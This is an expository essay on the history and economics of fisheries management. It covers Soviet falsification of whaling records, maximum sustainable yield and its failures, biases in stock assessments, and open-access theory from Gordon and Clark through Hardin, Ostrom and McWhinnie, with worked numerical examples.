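The crew and scientists filled in a form called a whale passport for every whale. One side gave the time and place of the kill and the names of the catcher and harpooner. On the other, a scientist recorded the whale's sex, length, blubber thickness and stomach contents, and whether it was pregnant or producing milk. Workers also kept a journal on the cutting deck. These records were secret and mostly accurate.

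The second set was for other countries. Every day or week, the fleet's inspector and an officer called the engineer of whaling went through the catch records to hide anything illegal. They deleted calves, nursing mothers and whales caught in closed areas. They also deleted protected species or recorded them as legal ones, so a blue whale might be listed as a fin whale. If a whale was slightly too short, they added half a metre or a metre to its recorded length. That raised its official weight, so they sometimes reduced the recorded length of a larger whale to compensate.

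The fleets reported a few violations to make their figures believable. According to Berzin, the ministry told them how many to admit to, and the usual figure for nursing females was 5 per cent. The ministry then checked that the fleets' combined figures stayed within the quota and sent them to the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics, which kept the commission's catch records.

The Soviet Union reported 185,778 whales from the Antarctic and killed at least 338,336. The falsification varied a great deal by species:

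| Species, Antarctic, 1946–86 | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Blue (including pygmy blue) | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |

Ivashchenko and colleagues estimate that Soviet fleets illegally killed about 180,000 whales, including those taken in the North Pacific. This is roughly the difference between the true and reported totals, so it leaves out illegally killed whales that were reported under a false species or length. The real number must therefore be higher.

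Humpbacks suffered most. The *Slava* and the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* killed about 25,000 of them south of Australia and New Zealand in two seasons, from 1959 to 1961, although the commission's limit for all countries together was 1,250 a season. Shore stations in eastern Australia and New Zealand soon closed because they could not find enough whales. In the eastern North Pacific, Soviet crews killed most of the right whales that had survived nineteenth-century whaling, and a later survey estimated that about 30 remained.

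The false records also misled the commission about which whales needed protection. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific killed many small female sperm whales and reported large males. The commission concluded that the males needed protection and lowered the minimum length from 11.6 metres to 9.2 metres to shift hunting towards females, which were already badly depleted.

### The plan and the treaty

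The convention required each factory ship to carry a national inspector. Soviet inspectors worked for the same ministry as the whalers and received the same bonuses, so an inspector who stopped an illegal hunt cut his own pay. Alexei Solyanik, the most successful and most feared fleet commander, had his son as an inspector. Berzin writes that the inspectors' manual ended with an instruction to do everything in their power to help meet the target.

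Some inspectors tried to enforce the rules anyway. In 1968 the inspector with the *Vladivostok* fleet cabled Moscow that it was killing bowhead whales, a protected species, and asked that the captain be told to leave the area. About two weeks later, the ministry ordered the captain to stop. The inspector's report that year listed 869 illegally caught whales but only 91 fines, totalling 1,540 roubles for 21 people, or about 73 roubles per person. The average salary on one fleet was 3,600 roubles a year, so a 25 per cent bonus for a full year would have been worth 900 roubles.

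The Soviet Union ratified the whaling convention in 1948, so its officials had a duty to the treaty as well as to the plan. These duties openly conflicted on the *Dalniy Vostok* in 1968. Inspectors had forbidden the crews to hunt undersized sperm whales, and there was little else to catch. Moscow replied that the inspectors should join the captains in taking "all measures necessary" to meet the target, and the fleet began killing undersized whales in large numbers.

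Later that season two telegrams arrived at the same time. One, from the first vice-minister of fisheries, condemned the illegal catches, and the other suggested that the fleet add 12,000 tonnes to its target. The inspectors gave the captains and harpooners their strictest warning. The captains began to avoid nursing females and caught nothing for the next three days. By the autumn the fleet was killing undersized whales and nursing mothers again, and the inspectors wrote that no fine or reprimand could prevent it, because otherwise the fleet would miss its target.

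So the crews could follow the treaty when their superiors insisted on it, at least for a few days. Most of the time they were loyal to the ministry, which was loyal to the plan, so more devoted whalers would have killed more whales. The state had adopted both the treaty and the plan, but it paid people only to carry out the plan.

If Soviet crews had followed the treaty, they would have spared most of the humpbacks and right whales they killed. This would have done little for fin whales, because whalers of all nations killed more than 250,000 of them in the Southern Ocean in the 1950s, mostly within the rules, and over forty years the Soviet fleets caught fewer fin whales there than they reported.

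### What the biologists told Moscow

Scientists sailed with nearly all the Soviet fleets and wrote a report after each season. In 1956 the biologist S. K. Klumov warned that the next year's target for the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, was unrealistic and would force crews to take undersized whales. In 1962 scientists from the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* reported that three humpback stocks were "almost completely wiped out." A report on two North Pacific fleets in 1967 found that 72 per cent of one fleet's catch and 86 per cent of the other's was undersized. Officials stamped these reports secret and put them in storage.

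Yuri Mikhalev joined the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* in 1964, aged 26. The first whale he saw on deck was a Bryde's whale, a species that lives in warm water. The senior biologist recorded it as a sei whale, on the orders of the KGB officer aboard, because recording a Bryde's whale would have shown that the fleet was hunting outside the Antarctic. Mikhalev and some colleagues later complained to the authorities, who stopped his pay for eight months.

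He kept writing letters, and eventually the fisheries minister, Alexander Ishkov, summoned the group to Moscow. Mikhalev told Clapham and Ivashchenko that Ishkov offered to stop the whaling the next day if they could tell him what would replace its products in the Five-Year Plan, but they could not. When Mikhalev said that there would be no whales left for their grandchildren, Ishkov replied, "Your grandchildren aren't the ones who can remove me from my job!"

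Ishkov plainly had his own career in mind, but he was also describing whom he answered to, and his superiors judged him by output. The warnings did not change their orders, so better knowledge of the stocks did not save the whales.

Berzin complained in 1959 that the *Aleut* was killing gray whales, and officials accused him of slandering the whalers. He continued to protest in secret reports but told no outsiders, and he helped the regional censor prevent leaks because he thought this was in the state's interest. He refused to blame the crews and compared doing so to blaming soldiers for what they do in a war.

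### Foreign suspicions and Japanese records

Other countries had noticed that something was wrong with the Soviet figures. The Committee of Three found that catch rates and average whale lengths were falling for every other nation, while the Soviet figures followed no pattern. The committee left most of the Soviet figures out of its analysis. Solyanik told Holt at a meeting that the committee "should not waste too much time" on the Soviet data.

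Researchers used to shoot numbered steel tags into whales so that they could trace the animals' movements when whalers killed them and recovered the tags. In 1962 the Soviet Union returned two tags and reported that they came from a sperm whale and a fin whale. According to the commission's records, researchers had fired both into humpbacks. In 1965 the Australian biologist Graeme Chittleborough calculated that humpbacks were dying much faster than the known catches could explain, and hinted at who was responsible.

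Norwegian whaling companies discussed Soviet cheating openly among themselves in 1960. Nobody raised it formally at the commission, partly for fear that the Soviet Union would leave and end any hope of an agreement. The commission also had no procedure for one country to report another's violations.

In the mid-1950s Norway proposed putting international observers on factory ships, but the scheme began only in 1972. The Soviet Union delayed it, insisting at one point that its observers come from communist countries and at another that members first renegotiate the national shares. Japan often helped delay it. Under the final arrangement, Japan and the Soviet Union placed observers on each other's ships, while Japan was buying Soviet whale meat. Crews on the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* continued to falsify catch records, for example by recording three minke whales as two larger ones. When illegally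 caught whales came alongside, officers sometimes invited the observers to a cabin for food and vodka.

Japanese whalers also falsified records. In 1964 the commission's scientists complained that a suspicious number of whales, especially sperm whales, measured exactly the minimum length or slightly more. From 1999 the scientist Toshio Kasuya, sometimes working with a former whaling station manager, described how Japanese land stations had routinely falsified the length and sex of sperm whales. The stations had also misreported catches of Bryde's whales until at least 1987, after the moratorium took effect.

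Private companies owned these stations, so cheating did not require a Soviet plan. A financial reason to ignore the minimum length was enough when nobody independent measured the whales. However, Ivashchenko and colleagues found no evidence that Japan's violations approached the Soviet scale or that its government had planned them at the highest level.

### How the true figures survived

The number of Soviet fleets fell as whale populations declined. Four of the five fleets that remained in the early 1970s stopped whaling between 1975 and 1979, and the last stopped in 1987. In November 1993 Alexei Yablokov, an adviser to President Boris Yeltsin, told a conference of marine mammal scientists in Texas what the fleets had done.

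Correcting the figures took another two decades. Research institutes were supposed to burn the whale passports once the scientists had written their reports, and they destroyed most of them. Dmitry Tormosov, a biologist who had also worked as an inspector, thought this was a waste of good data. He secretly kept more than 57,000 passports covering fifteen years of catches by the *Yuriy Dolgorukiy* fleet. Researchers used them to reconstruct much of the Antarctic catch.

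For the North Pacific, Ivashchenko and Clapham's team relied largely on secret reports they found in Russian public archives. Even some of these were false. The *Dalniy Vostok*'s production report for 1967 lists no right whales, although the inspectors and scientists aboard had counted 132. Reports for several seasons are still missing, so the North Pacific total of about 195,800 whales includes an estimated 5,600 sperm whales that nobody has been able to trace.

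## Maximum sustainable yield as the official target, 1949 to the present

In 1949, the year the International Whaling Commission first met, the US State Department adopted maximum sustainable yield (MSY) as its general target for how much to catch. MSY is the largest catch that a stock can replace each year. Most fisheries regulators have since adopted the same target, although an official who applies it in good faith can still destroy a stock.

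### Tuna boats and free passage, 1949 to 1958

In 1945 President Truman proclaimed that the United States could create zones off its coast to conserve fish. It created none, but Latin American governments cited the proclamation when they closed their waters to American tuna boats. According to a Sea Grant profile of the historian Carmel Finley's research, the State Department worried that a country that could keep out fishing boats might later keep out other ships, including the US Navy's.

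Wilbert McLeod Chapman, the department's first fisheries attaché, responded with the US High Seas Fishery Policy of 1949. Its goal was "maximum production of food from the sea on a sustained basis", and it cited no scientific papers. The goal suited the department. If conservation means taking the largest lasting catch, fish that nobody catches are wasted. A coastal state could then justify excluding foreigners only by showing that a stock was already fully fished, which few countries had the data to do.

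In *All the Fish in the Sea*, Finley (2011) describes how American diplomats then promoted MSY abroad. A United Nations conference on fisheries adopted it as an international goal in 1955. In *Maximum sustained yield*, Finley and Oreskes (2013) argue that this history undermines the usual explanation of overfishing, that individuals cannot restrain themselves. On their account, governments chose a policy that encouraged fishing, and did so for foreign policy reasons. Chapman faithfully served a department that was not mainly concerned with fish.

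Tsikliras and Froese trace the idea of maximum sustainable yield (MSY) to work by Baranov in 1918 and by Hjort and colleagues in 1933, before diplomats took it up. In 1949, regulators still lacked a practical way to calculate MSY for a real stock.

### Schaefer's straight line

Milner Schaefer published one in 1954, in the bulletin of a tuna commission. His surplus production model joins the logistic growth curve to a fishing fleet, and it needs only records of catches and fishing effort. Once the example stock had settled, 100 boats landed 750 tonnes each, 200 boats landed 500 and 300 boats landed 250. These points lie on a straight line:

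catch per boat = 1,000 − 2.5E

Multiplying the catch per boat by the number of boats, E, gives a total catch of 1,000E − 2.5E². The total is largest with 200 boats, at 100,000 tonnes. A biologist could calculate this from harbour records without counting the fish.

The line is right only if the stock has had time to adjust to each fleet size. Suppose 100 boats are fishing a settled stock of 750,000 tonnes and 200 more arrive. In the first year all 300 land about 750 tonnes each, because they are drawing down fish that built up earlier. A biologist who took that year as typical would conclude that extra boats do no harm. Schaefer's own method allowed for yearly changes in the stock, but many later users assumed that catches had settled. An FAO text criticises such models for treating the population as a "black box" in which the same effort always ends in the same yield.

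### MSY in law

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires coastal states to keep fished species at, or restore them to, levels that can produce MSY, allowing for environmental and economic factors. The European Union's 2013 fisheries law aims to bring stocks above those levels. It also required every stock to be fished at a rate consistent with MSY by 2020, a deadline the EU missed. Canada's thresholds for northern cod are also based on MSY.

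American law changed more. A 1976 act made the goal "optimum yield", which meant MSY adjusted for economic, social and ecological reasons. McEvoy called this a "slippery and ill-defined standard". Officials could set the catch above or below MSY until 1996, when Congress allowed only reductions.

For a long time managers understood their job more simply. Healey (1984) writes that they were expected to maintain a productive stock, and people assumed that if they did so with little interference to the industry, the rest would work out.

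### Eleven years of a fixed catch

In the example, an official who takes that job seriously manages a stock of 500,000 tonnes, the size that gives the largest yield. The stock grows by 100,000 tonnes a year. The official's scientists overestimate it by 30 per cent, at 650,000 tonnes. The official allows boats to take a fifth of that estimate, the correct share for MSY, and holds the catch at 130,000 tonnes every year.

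In the first year the stock grows by 100,000 tonnes, loses 130,000 and ends at 470,000. The smaller stock grows slightly less the next year, so the decline is slightly larger. The table compares this with a second official who makes the same 30 per cent error but has the stock reassessed every year and allows a catch of a fifth of the new estimate.

| End of year | Stock with catch fixed at 130,000 tonnes | Stock with catch at a fifth of each estimate |
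|---|---|---|
| 1 | 470,000 | 470,000 |
| 2 | 440,000 | 447,000 |
| 3 | 408,000 | 430,000 |
| 5 | 339,000 | 405,000 |
| 8 | 197,000 | 383,000 |
| 10 | 46,000 | 374,000 |
| 11 | 0 | 370,000 |

The second official's boats actually take 26 per cent of the stock, because the estimate is always too high. But the catch shrinks with the stock, so the decline slows. The stock settles at 350,000 tonnes and yields 91,000 tonnes a year, only 9 per cent below the maximum. Under the fixed catch, the share removed rises every year, and in the tenth year the boats take almost as much as the whole stock weighed at the start of the year. A real fleet might fail to find that many fish, as the whalers failed to fill their limit in 1962–63, but by then the stock would already be very small.

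A fixed catch is dangerous even if the estimate is perfect. Suppose the official allows exactly 100,000 tonnes a year, and one poor spawning year cuts the stock to 450,000. The stock then adds only 99,000 tonnes before the catch is taken, so it shrinks by 1,000. It shrinks by a little more each year, and without a good year it is gone in just under half a century. Good years do not make up for bad ones, because a stock above 500,000 tonnes also grows by less than 100,000 and falls back towards 500,000. If the official instead allowed a fifth of the 450,000 tonnes, the catch would be 90,000 and the stock would recover by 9,000 in the first year.

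Gulland and Boerema, in *Scientific Advice on Catch Levels* (1973), proposed several alternatives to a single MSY figure. One was the catch that corresponds to a chosen harvesting rate, the method the second official uses. Another was the replacement yield, the catch that leaves the stock the same size for now. For a stock of 450,000 tonnes, the replacement yield is 99,000 tonnes, which would prevent the decline but would not rebuild the stock.

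### Larkin's epitaph and the defence of MSY

Natural fluctuations also reduce a stock's average yield. If the example stock swings between 400,000 and 600,000 tonnes, it grows by 96,000 tonnes a year at either size, so a yearly catch of 100,000 tonnes is too high even though the average size, 500,000 tonnes, is the one that gives the most growth. The growth rate and the stock size that the habitat can support can change too. Free and colleagues linked stocks' productivity to sea temperature and estimated in 2019 that global MSY had fallen by 4 per cent since 1930. Szuwalski (2019) objected that their choice of model made the result questionable.

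Boats that catch several species at once can wipe out the slower-growing ones, as whalers nearly did with blue whales. Protecting the slower-growing species means catching less of the others. If a fish with an r of 0.16 lives alongside the example stock, a fishing rate of 8 per cent would produce that fish's MSY, but the catch from the example stock would drop from 100,000 tonnes to 64,000. Even a skilled official cannot set a single rate that produces the maximum from both.

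The Canadian biologist Peter Larkin raised problems of this kind in a 1976 lecture, published as *An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield* (Larkin 1977). He warned that fishing at MSY could destroy the less productive local populations within a stock, and that regulators could not maximise the yield of every species at once. In a mock epitaph in verse, he complained that MSY "advocated yields too high" and did not settle who should get the fish.

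MSY survived, partly because lawyers and biologists gave it a different role. A 1995 United Nations agreement on fish that cross national boundaries treats the fishing rate that gives MSY as a limit to stay below. Staying below it can mean only a small loss of catch. If the fleet takes 15 per cent of the example stock each year instead of 20, the stock settles at 625,000 tonnes and yields 93,750 tonnes a year. The catch is about 6 per cent smaller, and 25 per cent more fish remain in the sea. If the official still overestimates the stock by 30 per cent, the real rate is 19.5 per cent, just within the limit.

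Finley concludes that the law built around MSY makes it impossible for new science to enter fisheries policy. The changes of 1995 and 1996 suggest this conclusion is too strong, though both kept MSY as the reference point.

### Assessments that are too hopeful

Regulators now commonly use a harvest control rule, a formula that turns a stock assessment into a catch limit. *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (2024) notes that most such rules rely on one estimate of total biomass, which contains errors. The second official survived a constant error of 30 per cent, but an error that grew as the stock shrank would be much more dangerous.

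Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, looked for such errors in 986 assessments of 230 stocks. Because nobody knows the true number of fish, they compared the biomass estimate for an old assessment's final year with the estimate for that same year in the newest assessment, which has more data. They made 756 of these comparisons, expressing each biomass as a share of the stock's historical peak.

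Old assessments had been too high for 152 stocks and too low for 77. The average overestimate was 11.5 per cent, but 8.5 per cent of the assessments gave more than twice the later figure. The error was worst for depleted stocks. In a statistical model, estimates for stocks below a tenth of their peak, which Edgar and colleagues call collapsed, halved after fourteen years of hindsight. A rule that allowed a catch of a fifth of such an estimate would take two fifths of the fish, enough to stop the example stock from ever recovering.

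Many depleted stocks also seemed to be recovering when they were not. Assessments overestimated stock size in the most recent years but not in earlier ones, so a flat trend looked like a rise. Edgar and colleagues call these "phantom recoveries". They calculate that 24 of the 230 stocks have collapsed if past errors continue at the same rate, compared with 13 in current assessments. Their widely reported figure of 85 per cent more collapsed stocks comes from this comparison.

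In *Taking stock of global fisheries*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, Froese and Pauly (2024) blamed models that overestimate how many young fish depleted stocks will produce. They recommended simpler models close to Schaefer's and, when there is strong doubt, catch limits based on the low end of the estimated range. They also wrote that 29 per cent of the stocks FAO calls "maximally sustainably fished" are overfished. This seems to be a misreading, since the 29 per cent in Edgar's paper is the increase in the number of stocks below a fifth of their peak, from 41 to 53.

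Other scientists rejected the findings. Steven Cadrin, who has assessed stocks for decades, called them "invalid" in West Hawaii Today's *Counting all the fish in the sea may be even trickier* (2024), partly because the newest assessments may be just as wrong as the old ones. Random errors in the newest assessments would not explain why two thirds of the stocks were revised downwards, but they could explain some of the difference between depleted and healthy stocks. A stock whose newest estimate happens to be too low is more likely to be classed as depleted. Edgar and colleagues got similar results when they classified stocks by their condition five years earlier, but that check relied on the same assessments, so it does not fully answer the objection.

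The fisheries scientist Ray Hilborn criticised the paper before an advisory committee, according to the minutes in the Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council's *153rd Meeting of the Scientific and Statistical Committee* (2024). He said that assessors already measure this kind of bias, and that Edgar's team should have used geometric means instead of medians, though the paper's 11.5 per cent figure is a geometric mean. His more important argument was that stocks usually become overfished because fewer young fish survive after the environment changes, or because boats ignore the scientific advice. *Abrupt declines in fish productivity often precede stock collapses in marine fisheries* supports the environmental explanation, but it calculates productivity from the same kind of modelled biomass that Edgar's team distrusts.

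None of these errors requires dishonesty. Satterthwaite (2023), in *The reproducibility crisis meets stock assessment science*, shows how choosing which assessments to redo or review can introduce bias. If reviewers recheck estimates that would force painful catch cuts and accept those that would not, more of the overly optimistic errors go uncorrected, even when every reviewer checks carefully.

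### The world's stocks in 2026

FAO's latest global report, published in June 2026, classes 37.6 per cent of marine stocks as overfished and the rest as fished within sustainable levels, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). The figures are for 2023, as the Japanese research institute JIRCAS notes. An FAO review published a year earlier put the overfished share at 35.5 per cent, World Fishing reported. A new method that covers more stocks, described by the seafood certification body MSC (2026), may account for some of the increase.

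Large fisheries do better than small ones. Wyke (2026) reports in *Five takeaways from the FAO's SOFIA Report 2026* that sustainably fished stocks supplied 72.6 per cent of the assessed catch in 2023, and that just over 91 per cent of assessed tuna stocks were in good condition. Regions also differ widely. UN News (2025) reported that over 90 per cent of stocks off the Pacific coast of the United States and Canada were sustainably fished. Manuel Barange, FAO's fisheries director, told Mongabay that poor management was a bigger problem than illegal fishing.

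The word "overfished" covers a wide range of conditions. Hilborn (2021), in *Ray Hilborn on the Global Fishing Index 2021 report*, objects to applying it to every stock below BMSY, the size that gives the largest yield, because a stock managed perfectly around that size would be below it about half the time. Global figures also miss a great deal of fishing because about half of the world's stocks have no assessment, as Hilborn told The New York Times in a story reprinted by West Hawaii Today. India and Indonesia, which have some of the most troubled fisheries, do not assess their stocks thoroughly.

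## The economics of open access, 1954 to 1990

Maximum sustainable yield leaves out the cost of catching the fish. In the summer of 1951 the Canadian fisheries department sent a young economist, H. Scott Gordon, to survey the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024), in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, trace his later theory to this trip. Lobster landings on the island had not risen for years, although the numbers of traps and fishermen had grown substantially, so each fisherman caught less on average.

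Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation arose because the sea's resources "yield no economic rent." Rent here means the income left after all costs, including the wages and returns people could have earned in other work. If a fishery earns rent and anyone may enter, somebody will buy a boat to get a share of it. More boats enter until the average boat only just covers its costs.

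A boat catches qB tonnes a year. If fish sell for p a tonne and a boat costs c a year to run, boats stop arriving when pqB equals c, so the stock settles at:

B = c/(pq)

Suppose a boat in the example fishery costs $400,000 a year, fish sell for $1,000 a tonne, and q is 0.001. The stock settles at 400,000 tonnes and supports 240 boats, which land 96,000 tonnes a year. This catch is worth $96 million, which equals the total cost of the boats, so the fishery earns no rent. A biologist might still see little wrong, because the catch is only 4 per cent below the maximum.

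Gordon's own algebra was simpler. He assumed that the stock falls in a straight line as the catch rises, so extra boats add less and less to the total catch but never reduce it. Schaefer replaced that line with the logistic curve in 1957, and economists now call the result the Gordon–Schaefer model.

### Doubling the catching power

If every boat in the example gets equipment that doubles q to 0.002 at no extra cost, the 240 boats at first land fish at a rate of 800 tonnes a year each instead of 400, and their owners make large profits. But the fishing mortality rate F is now 0.48, which is more than the stock can withstand, so fish become scarcer and boats start to lose money and leave. The stock settles at 200,000 tonnes with 160 boats, which land 64,000 tonnes a year. Each boat again lands 400 tonnes and makes no profit, and the public gets a third less fish than before.

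Under open access, better equipment increases the catch while the stock is well above BMSY and reduces it once the stock is below. If q had started at 0.0005, the stock would have settled at 800,000 tonnes and yielded 64,000 tonnes a year. Doubling q to 0.001 would then have raised the annual catch to 96,000 tonnes. The owners make no lasting profit whether the catch rises or falls.

A single owner who controls the whole fishery can choose the number of boats. The owner's yearly profit is the growth of the stock multiplied by the profit on each tonne, p − c/(qB). It is largest when:

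B = K/2 + c/(2pq)

The table shows the effect of the same equipment under both arrangements.

| Arrangement | q | Stock (tonnes) | Boats | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 0.001 | 400,000 | 240 | 96,000 | 0 |
| Open access | 0.002 | 200,000 | 160 | 64,000 | 0 |
| Single owner | 0.001 | 700,000 | 120 | 84,000 | $36 million |
| Single owner | 0.002 | 600,000 | 80 | 96,000 | $64 million |

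The skippers are equally loyal and skilled under open access and single ownership. Their better equipment halves the stock and leaves nobody richer under open access, whereas under a single owner it adds $28 million a year and the stock stays above BMSY, the biomass that produces the maximum sustainable yield. But the owner gets all of that money and employs only half as many crews as work under open access, so a fishing town might reasonably oppose a move to single ownership.

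### Scott's single owner

The idea that ownership would encourage restraint is older than Gordon's paper. Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of ‘The Tragedy of the Commons’*, quotes a 1919 report on Alaskan salmon canning by two American government biologists. They thought canners would cooperate with conservation if they could lease fishing grounds whose value depended on the fish.

Anthony Scott, another Canadian economist, examined ownership more closely in a 1955 article, which a former student summarised in a speech, *Tribute to Anthony Scott on the Fiftieth Anniversary* (2005). Scott showed that an owner who thinks only about the current season will do no better than open access. Such an owner sends out another boat whenever it will cover its costs, and so runs the stock down to the same level, c/(pq). The outcomes differ only if the owner cares how this year's catch affects later ones.

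The owner's time horizon matters as much as the property right, because a skipper who faithfully serves an impatient owner will fish the stock much as a competitor under open access would.

### Clark and the last whale

Even a far-sighted owner may not want to keep the fish. Clark (1973), in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, treated a stock as an investment that has to compete with other investments. Let d be the discount rate, the yearly return that the owner could earn elsewhere. When the stock is B, one more tonne left in the water adds r(1 − 2B/K) tonnes to yearly growth. If catching costs almost nothing, the owner should sell fish until that return has risen to d, which gives:

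B = (K/2)(1 − d/r)

With r = 0.4 and d = 0.10, the owner of the example stock keeps 375,000 tonnes and catches 93,750 a year. As d rises towards r, the most profitable stock to keep shrinks to zero.

A whale population grows much more slowly. Suppose r is 0.05, with the same K and price. Then d is twice r, and the owner does best by killing every animal. At 500,000 tonnes, the size that gives the largest yield, the whales add 12,500 tonnes a year, worth $12.5 million. Selling all 500,000 tonnes would raise $500 million, which would earn $50 million a year at 10 per cent. A manager who faithfully served shareholders interested only in their return would sell them all, and a more accurate whale count would not change that decision.

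The assumption about costs matters a great deal. Sinn (1982) pointed out that under Gordon's view of costs, in which each tonne gets more expensive to catch as the stock thins out, even a very slow-growing species should not go extinct. Clark, a mathematician, and the economist Gordon Munro had already published a version with costs in 1975. For a single owner it becomes:

d = r(1 − 2B/K) + r(1 − B/K) × c/(pqB − c)

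If the whale-like stock costs as much to hunt as the example fish, the owner keeps 500,000 tonnes at a discount rate of 10 per cent, instead of none. But better hunting equipment can still reduce the stock when the whales have an owner. If it doubles q, the owner keeps only about 290,000 tonnes.

High hunting costs also don't protect a species when hunters can find the last animals cheaply. Pigeon netters used the telegraph to locate flocks, and whalers' catches of fin whales paid for the voyages on which they also shot blue whales.

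Another complication is that an owner who sells a whole stock at once may drive the price down. *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* lets the benefit from each extra tonne change with the size of the harvest. It finds that when the interest rate exceeds the species' growth potential, wiping the species out is the best plan only if the stock starts small. This suggests that an owner who would preserve a healthy stock might finish off one that somebody else had already depleted.

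### The great fish war

Many fish cross borders, so no single country can act as their owner. In the 1970s several countries were in open conflict over fishing rights. In *The Great Fish War*, Levhari and Mirman (1980) modelled two countries that share a stock. Each country plans for the indefinite future and takes the other's catch into account.

In the model, an unfished stock has size 1. If the countries leave an amount y in the sea, it grows to y^a by the next season. Each country's benefit is the logarithm of its catch, so each extra fish is worth less the more the country has already caught. Each country weights next season's benefit by w relative to this season's.

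If the two countries plan together, they leave a share aw of the stock each season. If each chooses its own best catch, given what the other is doing, they leave aw/(2 − aw). With a = 0.5 and w = 0.9, they leave 45 per cent when they plan together and 29 per cent when they plan separately. The stock settles at these same percentages of its unfished size. The combined catch is also about 17 per cent smaller when they plan separately, so both countries end up with less fish.

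In this model, both governments plan ahead, and each fleet does exactly what its government wants. Each country still leaves too few fish because the other will catch some of those it leaves, so more devoted officials would not change the outcome.

But Levhari and Mirman also assumed that each country responds only to the current stock and "not on previous behavior." Governments remember who broke an agreement. *The Great Fish War: A Cooperative Solution* (1982) examined whether the threat of retaliation could enforce cooperation, and Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, studied strategies that depend on past conduct. In the example above, suppose the countries agree to leave 45 per cent and share the catch equally, and each will return permanently to the fish war if the other cheats. Each then gains more by keeping the agreement than by breaking it. The threat works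 only if they can see each other's catches, and the members of the whaling commission could not.

### Hardin's pasture

Most people know this problem from "The Tragedy of the Commons", an article the biologist Garrett Hardin published in *Science* in 1968. Hardin argued that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all", using the example of a pasture open to everyone. A herdsman who adds a cow gets the whole value of the cow, while everyone who uses the pasture shares the damage to the grass. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

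Hardin was writing about human population. He used the pasture as an analogy for the earth, and he wanted governments to limit how many children people had. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990), who reviewed the evidence on his thesis, note that he did not mention Gordon or Scott.

Karpoff argues that Hardin misunderstood the cause. Hardin blamed individual freedom and growing demand in a finite world and favoured coercion, whereas the economists blamed the lack of any right to exclude others and favoured creating such rights. The fish war shows that two users can cause the problem without any population growth. Hardin and the economists also differed over what counts as a loss. The open-access fishery with 240 boats is not ruined in Hardin's sense, because it could land 96,000 tonnes a year for ever, but by Gordon's standard it has lost everything it could have earned.

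The contrast is a little overstated, because Hardin accepted that private property "or something formally like it" could prevent the tragedy. An enforced catch limit also restricts freedom, whether a ministry or an owner imposes it.

### Fishers who made their own rules

Gordon and Hardin both described a common resource as one that nobody controls. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop objected that economists had misunderstood common property, which had worked well in many societies since prehistoric times. Villagers who own a pasture together can keep outsiders off it and limit what each member takes, which nobody can do under open access.

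The political scientist Elinor Ostrom developed this point in *Governing the Commons* (1990), which compared many shared pastures, forests, irrigation systems and fisheries. One was the inshore fishery at Alanya, on the Turkish coast, where about a hundred men fished from small boats. By the early 1970s they were fighting over the best places to set their nets, sometimes violently. Members of the local cooperative spent about a decade trying out rules.

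Under the system the fishers arrived at, they list all licensed fishers and all fishing sites each September. The sites are far enough apart that nets at one do not block the fish from the next. The fishers draw lots for the sites. From September to January each boat moves one site east every day, and from January to May one site west, so everyone gets an equal chance at the migrating fish. Enforcement takes very little effort, because a man whose turn it is at a good site will notice if somebody else is there.

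Ostrom looked for features that long-lasting arrangements shared and that failed ones often lacked. She listed eight:

- clear boundaries to the resource and to the group that may use it;
- rules that suit local conditions and share costs in proportion to benefits;
- a say for most users in changing the rules;
- monitors who are users themselves or answer to them;
- penalties that start small and rise with repeated offences;
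- cheap and quick ways to settle disputes;
- a government that respects the users' right to organise;
- for larger systems, several layers of organisation, each built on the one below.

Most of these concern bargaining capability, meaning what people can agree on and enforce. The men at Alanya were about as skilled at fishing after the rules as before, but they had become better at reaching agreements and catching cheats.

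Alanya is weaker evidence about depletion than about conflict because its rules assign fishing spots but do not limit the total catch. Ostrom herself classed the arrangement as fragile. She also drew her conditions from cases she already knew had succeeded or failed, so they describe those cases better than they predict new ones.

Ostrom's conditions are also harder to meet when the users are governments. The whaling commission had no independent monitors for most of its history, and its members could exempt themselves from its rules. *The tragedy of the Commons* (2009), which compared local and European Union fisheries management, concluded that shared management can reduce the problem locally, but that Hardin's prediction is realistic for international institutions. The Mercatus Center's *Elinor Ostrom on the High Seas* gives a more hopeful account, crediting ideas close to hers with some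 of the recent progress in managing fisheries.

### Do more countries mean fewer fish?

If the theory is right, stocks shared by more countries should be in worse condition. McWhinnie tested this across the world's oceans in *The Tragedy of the Commons in International Fisheries* (2007; final version published in 2009). She started from Clark and Munro's model, extended to any number of identical countries. The table applies that model to the example stock, with q = 0.001 and no discounting.

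| Countries | Stock (tonnes) | Boats | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Combined yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700,000 | 120 | 84,000 | $36 million |
| 2 | 600,000 | 160 | 96,000 | $32 million |
| 5 | 500,000 | 200 | 100,000 | $20 million |
| 10 | 455,000 | 218 | 99,000 | $12 million |
| Open access | 400,000 | 240 | 96,000 | 0 |

The model assumes that each government chooses the catch that suits it best and that its fleet obeys. McWhinnie writes that if a government cannot control its fleet, the effect is similar to adding more countries. So in this model, crews who obey their government's limit help the fish, although they cannot remove the rivalry between governments.

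McWhinnie used FAO's ratings of 208 fish stocks, which run from underexploited to depleted and are based on data up to 1994 and 2002. For each stock, she counted the countries in whose waters boats had caught it, from one to 28. She controlled for the fish's price and growth rate, the climate, and the countries' wealth and stability.

A stock shared by two countries was 7 per cent more likely to be overexploited and 14 per cent more likely to be depleted than a stock in one country's waters. With five countries the figures were 28 and 60 per cent, and with ten they were 56 and 136 per cent. These are increases in fairly small probabilities, since only 27 of the 373 ratings were "depleted".

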